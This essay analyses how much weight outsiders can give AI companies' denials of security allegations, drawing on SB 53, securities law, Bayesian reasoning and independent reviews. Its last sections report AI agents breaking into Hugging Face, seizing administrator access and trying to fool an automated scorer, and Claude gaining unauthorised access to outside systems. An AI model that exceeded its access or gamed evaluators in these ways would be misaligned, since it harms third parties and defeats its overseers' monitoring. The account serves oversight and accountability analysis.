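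A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say nothing. The objection is sound for press statements. The law partly addresses it by requiring large companies to publish frameworks and risk summaries. But it sets no minimum standard for security, so a company can describe how it protects its model weights in general terms that would be hard to prove false.

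### Which thefts a company must report

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

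Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model's weights and nobody gets hurt. SB 53's rule on weights would not require the company to report the theft to the state. But if the company knew about the theft and told a newspaper that its weights were safe, it could be penalized under the law's ban on false statements.

Late changes to the bill contributed to this result. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state later said even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor made a mistake by vetoing his broader bill.

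### Which employees it protects

SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, these incidents include a theft of weights that causes only property loss. An engineer who guards the weights therefore probably qualifies, but a researcher who merely notices that everyone can open them may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing the group of covered employees. Other employees who report violations can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

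Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a company states in its framework that only a small team can copy the weights, and an engineer knows that hundreds of people can, the engineer can report a false statement without having to show that a disaster is likely.

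The list does not include reporters or outside evaluators such as METR, so this provision does not protect employees for speaking to Reuters or METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did safety work that might make them covered employees, but the provision would not protect what Tomek Korbak told METR.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, except with those accused in them. This should make it harder for a company's leaders to say later that they never heard a warning.

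### Enforcement by December 2026

California is not publicly known to have penalised any company under SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) wrote in November that the state was still making important choices about how to implement the law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on what covered employees have reported. Both will publish only anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many warnings there were but not which companies they concerned.

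California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The published summary of the announcement refers to California laws in general and does not name SB 53. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that Bonta wants more details about the security of OpenAI's models. The subpoena may require OpenAI to tell him things that it would not tell Casar or Reuters.

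New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both laws were still bills. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

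### What companies tell investors and customers

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and half-truths about material facts in connection with buying or selling shares. It applies to unlisted companies like OpenAI as well as listed ones. Whoever sues must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading statements does not let investors sue over pure silence. They can sue if an omission made something the company did say misleading.

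Courts also reject claims based on puffery, meaning promotional statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In July 2024, the judge in the SEC's fraud case against SolarWinds dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company had praised its security in general terms. He let the SEC pursue claims about a security statement on the company's website, which described its access controls and password rules. The SEC alleged that employees had far more access than they needed. It dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the website's description was false.

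Once a company lists its shares, investors can sue it over a false statement of material fact in the listing documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. OpenAI filed for a listing shortly before 12 June 2026, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). If OpenAI's final documents warn that many employees can reach valuable research, a spokesperson can hardly deny this to reporters. Anthropic, which has already listed, will have to describe in its annual reports how it manages cybersecurity risks.

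The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and does not have to prove intent. In 2010 it accused Twitter of misleading users with a privacy policy that promised measures to protect their information from unauthorised access. According to the FTC, almost all of Twitter's employees had been able to take administrative control of its systems. Twitter settled without paying a fine, but had to accept 20 years of restrictions.

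A fairly general promise about security can cause legal trouble if customers rely on it, but the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to them. Most ChatGPT users care much less about whether OpenAI's research notes are safe than about whether their conversations are. Duball mentions reports that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

### Which real replies could be actionable

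The table applies these rules to replies that companies have given. It shows what would follow if a reply were false, setting aside that some replies predate SB 53. It leaves out the claim that the 2023 intruder took no customer data, because that claim came from unnamed sources.

| Reply | Specific enough to be false? | Law most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes the protection of its technology seriously | No | Probably none |
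| OpenAI invests heavily in security | Only if it spends very little | Securities law, in an extreme case |
| OpenAI's monorepo does not hold the model weights | Yes | SB 53 or securities law |
| Much of OpenAI's most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls | Yes, as to the repositories; "strict" is arguable | Securities law |
| OpenAI regularly reviews its internal testing tools | Yes, if it does no reviews | SB 53 or securities law |
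| Leopold Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his dismissal | Yes, but the proof lies in managers' motives | Employment law, if he sued over the dismissal |
| Attaullah Baig's claims about WhatsApp are "distorted" | Hardly, without saying which claims | Probably none |
| Hackers exploited no vulnerability in a Microsoft product | Yes, though Microsoft can blame the standard | Federal law on false statements to Congress |

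The replies that carry the most legal risk are also the most informative. OpenAI sent Reuters facts about its repositories as well as a general assurance, though a lawyer who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would have told it to send just the assurance.

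## How much weight an outsider can give a rebuttal

A company's reply is evidence against an allegation only to the extent that the company would be more likely to give it if the allegation were false than if it were true. A denial that someone could later disprove tends to meet this test, because the company has much more to fear from issuing one when its staff are right.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

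The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance that the company would give a certain reply if the allegation is true, divided by the chance that it would give the same reply if the allegation is false. A ratio above 1 supports the allegation, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Bayes' rule, already applied to general assurances, multiplies the reader's earlier odds that the allegation is true by this ratio to give the odds after the reply.

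Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Even odds are 1 to 1, or 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%.

Take a reader who has seen an allegation but not the reply, and thinks the allegation as likely to be true as false. The percentages for how often companies would issue each reply are invented:

| Reply | Issued if the allegation is true | Issued if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the allegation is true, after the reply |
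|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assurance | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Narrowed denial | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Specific, checkable denial | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |

The general assurance again barely changes how likely the allegation is to be true. The narrowed denial makes it more likely, because a company that could deny the whole claim usually would.

The invented percentages in each column add up to more than 100% because one statement can contain both an assurance and a denial. For the same reason, a reader should not multiply the ratios of two sentences from one press release as though they were separate pieces of evidence. A denial also doesn't become stronger evidence when the press office sends it to five newspapers.

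### How sensitive the results are

The starting point matters a great deal. With the same ratios, readers who begin with different views end up far apart:

| Reply | Reader starts at 20% | Reader starts at 50% | Reader starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assurance | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| Narrowed denial | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| Specific, checkable denial | 6% | 20% | 50% |

A reader who was fairly sure that the staff were right should become unsure after a specific denial, but shouldn't conclude that they were wrong, because a likelihood ratio of 0.25 is only moderately strong evidence.

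The figure for narrowed denials is the least certain. Lawyers may have taught the press office to word everything cautiously, in which case the company would often narrow its denial even when the allegation was false. If it did so 50% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2 and the reader would end at 55%, barely above where they started. It helps to know how the company normally writes, because a narrow denial is more suspicious from a company that usually denies things flatly than from one that hedges about everything.

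A secretive company's specific denials are as informative as anyone else's. Suppose it issues a specific denial in only 8% of cases where the allegation is false and 2% of cases where it is true. The ratio of the second rate to the first is still 0.25, so a reader who started at even odds would end up with a 20% probability that the allegation is true.

The result in the last row of the table depends mostly on the denial being checkable. If nobody could ever test the denial, perhaps 60% of companies with something to hide would issue it anyway, and the reader should finish at 43%. If outsiders with access to the company's records were certain to test it within a month, perhaps only 5% would take the risk, and the reader should finish at 6%. The prospect of inspection makes a company's statements more believable even before anyone inspects them. Legal penalties for false statements, where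 they apply, help in the same way.

However, fear of exposure does not prevent honest mistakes. A spokesperson may repeat what the security team believes, and the team may have missed something.

### The same test for the accuser

For an employee's statement, the ratio is the chance that this person would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. Both chances are small because most employees who notice a weakness never speak publicly, but the ratio can still be high. If 2% of employees who know about a real weakness would describe it to a reporter, and 0.2% would make the same claim about a company without the weakness, the ratio is 10.

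A reader who gave the allegation a 20% chance before anyone spoke should then give it 71%. If the company replies with a specific denial, the chance drops to 38%. After a general assurance, it stays at 70%. (These figures are invented too.)

A grudge reduces the ratio because it gives someone a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true. If a dismissed employee's ratio is only 2, the same reader moves from 20% to 33%. A sacrifice increases the ratio. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI shares when he refused to promise silence, and few people would give up that much to invent a story. But a sacrifice is mainly evidence that someone believes the claim, and they could still be mistaken.

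Large companies also have many potential accusers. If 5,000 current and former employees each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of making a mistaken or malicious claim, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The fact that somebody has complained about a large company is therefore weak evidence. The details of the complaint, and whether other people support it, matter more.

If five witnesses each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and reached their views separately, their combined ratio is 243, enough to take a reader from even odds to over 99%. If four of them learnt about the weakness from the fifth, the combined ratio is still about 3. The ratio for the five people who spoke to Reuters about OpenAI is presumably somewhere in between, but readers cannot tell where.

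### Six ways of checking

Outsiders who want more than two competing statements need someone to look. The main ways of doing so differ in how much the person can see and in how far the company controls what they find. This table ranks them by access:

| Means of checking | Access | Independence from the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspection | Highest, if the law lets inspectors demand records | High | Inspectors often keep their findings confidential |
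| Embedded assessors, who work inside the company | High | Moderate | The company grants the access and can redact the results |
| Contracted auditors | Moderate, within an agreed scope | Fairly low | The company chooses and pays them |
| Court filings | Moderate | High | They cover only what matters to the case, and one side writes them |
| Outside hackers | Low | High | They stop at the first thing they cannot open |
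| Leaked documents | Lowest, often a few pages | High | The leaker chooses which pages |

Sources with more access to a company are usually less independent of it, so the best source depends on the question. Hackers and leakers are better at proving a company wrong than at proving it right. Hacktron's route into OpenAI's monorepo proved a weakness that no press statement could refute. If its three researchers had failed, they would have shown only that they did not get in that week. A leaked email can show that executives received a warning, but the absence of a leak is little evidence that they didn't.

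An outsider has to see nearly everything to clear a company of a security allegation. An assessor who can read the permission records for every copy of the weights could confirm that only 20 people can open the weights. A hacker could not confirm this. A wrongly accused company therefore has a reason to invite assessors in, though it may also have secrets it does not want them to see.

Court filings can be less reliable than their official appearance suggests. The charges over the recording device at OpenAI are the prosecutors' account until a court tests it. Filings still have an advantage over public statements, because a lawyer who signs a false filing risks more than a spokesperson who makes a false statement.

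### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Recent outside reviews of AI companies' internal practices mostly concern misalignment or the pace of research, not theft. They still help because the reviewers could compare what a company told the public with what it knew privately.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and an internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from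 the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This shows that what a company leaves out may be unrepresentative of what it knows, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic guards its weights. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it and, to its credit, did neither.

A similar gap appeared in Anthropic's figures for how much AI speeds up its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public report put the increase at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the private report added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks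 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

METR had far more access for that work than for the misalignment review, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence they could not discuss. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

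In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks reviewers should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and notice which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they reviewed.

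Her argument is strong for misalignment, which nobody has a settled way to measure, but it applies less well to the theft of weights. An auditor can confirm a claim as precise as "At most 20 people can copy this file," even though those people's names have to stay secret. For security claims, a plain verdict from a trustworthy reviewer may be the most the public can safely have.

Preparing for a review sometimes helps a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling material for METR's review, and found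 a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The July count was an honest mistake in a specific statement, and perhaps nobody would have caught it if METR had not been due to see the records. An outsider who reads "we investigated and found no evidence" should allow for this kind of error even from a company trying to be candid.

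Reviewers can also get a company to revise its text. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, explained the differences between them, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines METR and Anthropic had discussed.

### Who grants access, and who can redact

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It also says it cannot publish everything relevant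 to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over this team's reports. The company can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

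| Arrangement | What the assessors could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review of Anthropic, published October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site, with about 1,300 transcripts | Redaction of non-public information |
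| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

A company's veto over publication matters even if the company never uses it. Suppose a reviewer would clear 80% of well-protected companies and 20% of badly protected ones, so that a clean finding multiplies the odds of good protection by four. A company with a veto could quietly commission five reviews and allow only a favourable one to be published. If the reviewers judged independently, a badly protected company would have a 67% chance of at least one clean finding, and a well-protected company would be almost certain to get one. The published finding would then multiply the odds by only about 1.5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but readers can rule it out only if they know how many reviews a company commissioned,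 or if the reviewers can publish without its consent.

Redaction is a milder power, particularly when the assessor may disclose it. Scope also matters, because an assessor whose agreement covers misalignment may never examine who can copy the weights, and a favourable report on misalignment is no evidence about access to the weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in one exercise, but it was about the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

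The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments the companies made in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before there are agreed standards to audit against. An audit will help outsiders weigh a rebuttal only if it covers theft and somebody publishes the result.

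### One incident, told briefly and at length

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a short account of the Hugging Face break-in, and in August it gave much longer ones. Comparing them is the clearest available way to see how much a brief statement can leave out.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had been responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The post was more informative than a press line, but it was preliminary and fairly brief. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 26 August the company published a long post and a 37-page technical report, while METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own.

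| Subject | OpenAI in July | OpenAI in August |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | Staff saw forbidden activity in late May, and monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
| Discovery | Its security team found the activity internally | It did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it |
| The test environment | "Highly isolated" | Some controls "needed to be strengthened" |
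| Monitoring | It had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test | It was also not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests |
| Its own systems | Agents moved through its research testing environment | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster |

The July post's sentence about discovery was true, since an internal alert did set off the investigation. The post also credited Hugging Face's staff with detecting and stopping the intrusion on their side. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. But a reader of the post could easily have thought that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking another company.

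The warnings are the most damaging addition. OpenAI missed one chance in June, when the on-call staff let the test continue, and a second on 5 July, when responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The activity that led to the break-in began the next day. The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

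People at OpenAI had the relevant facts, but the facts did not reach those who could have stopped the tests, which is a more complicated failure than a manager ignoring a warning. A brief reply that "leaders were unaware" would have been true but would have hidden that colleagues knew.

OpenAI's two August documents also word one admission differently. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure and not just that an earlier response was possible. Axios and Forlini both quoted the milder version. The difference may be accidental, or different people may have finalized each document. Either way, someone who read only the technical report would think OpenAI had conceded less than someone who read only the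 other document.

The long post also supports the two employees who had warned executives by email about inadequate monitoring. OpenAI wrote in August, before The New York Times reported those emails, that its monitors of the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It added that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI thus came close to admitting outright that its monitoring was inadequate and that better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. This does not quite prove that following the employees' advice would have prevented it, because OpenAI had improved the system with the benefit of hindsight.

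OpenAI's long account still contains the familiar, narrow reassurance that the incident did not affect customer data. It also omits some useful details. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and did not respond to a question about them. She found the report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face released in July.

In July, OpenAI said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR's parallel report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), corrected the public understanding of their motive. It found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's August post also describes agents that carried on because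 they were worried about the scorer.

The reviewers were open about their limits. They planned two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they raised questions about its data. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they considered those agents often unreliable. They also wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

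OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside their scope, and they did not see its report before publication. The account of what staff knew in May, June and July therefore comes only from OpenAI. It is believable mainly because it is embarrassing, and a company would rarely invent its own failures. But these admissions do not show that OpenAI disclosed every failure. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with wide access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

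OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be thorough, because a false or evasive account would have been easy to expose. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and had already published them. Alabama's attorney general had just sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, Axios reports.

A company that loses its model weights or research notes would usually face much less pressure, because it would be both the victim and the keeper of the logs, and the thief would not want to publish a report. If staff alleged such a theft, even a long reply from the company would deserve less trust than OpenAI's account of Hugging Face, unless an assessor had seen the same logs.
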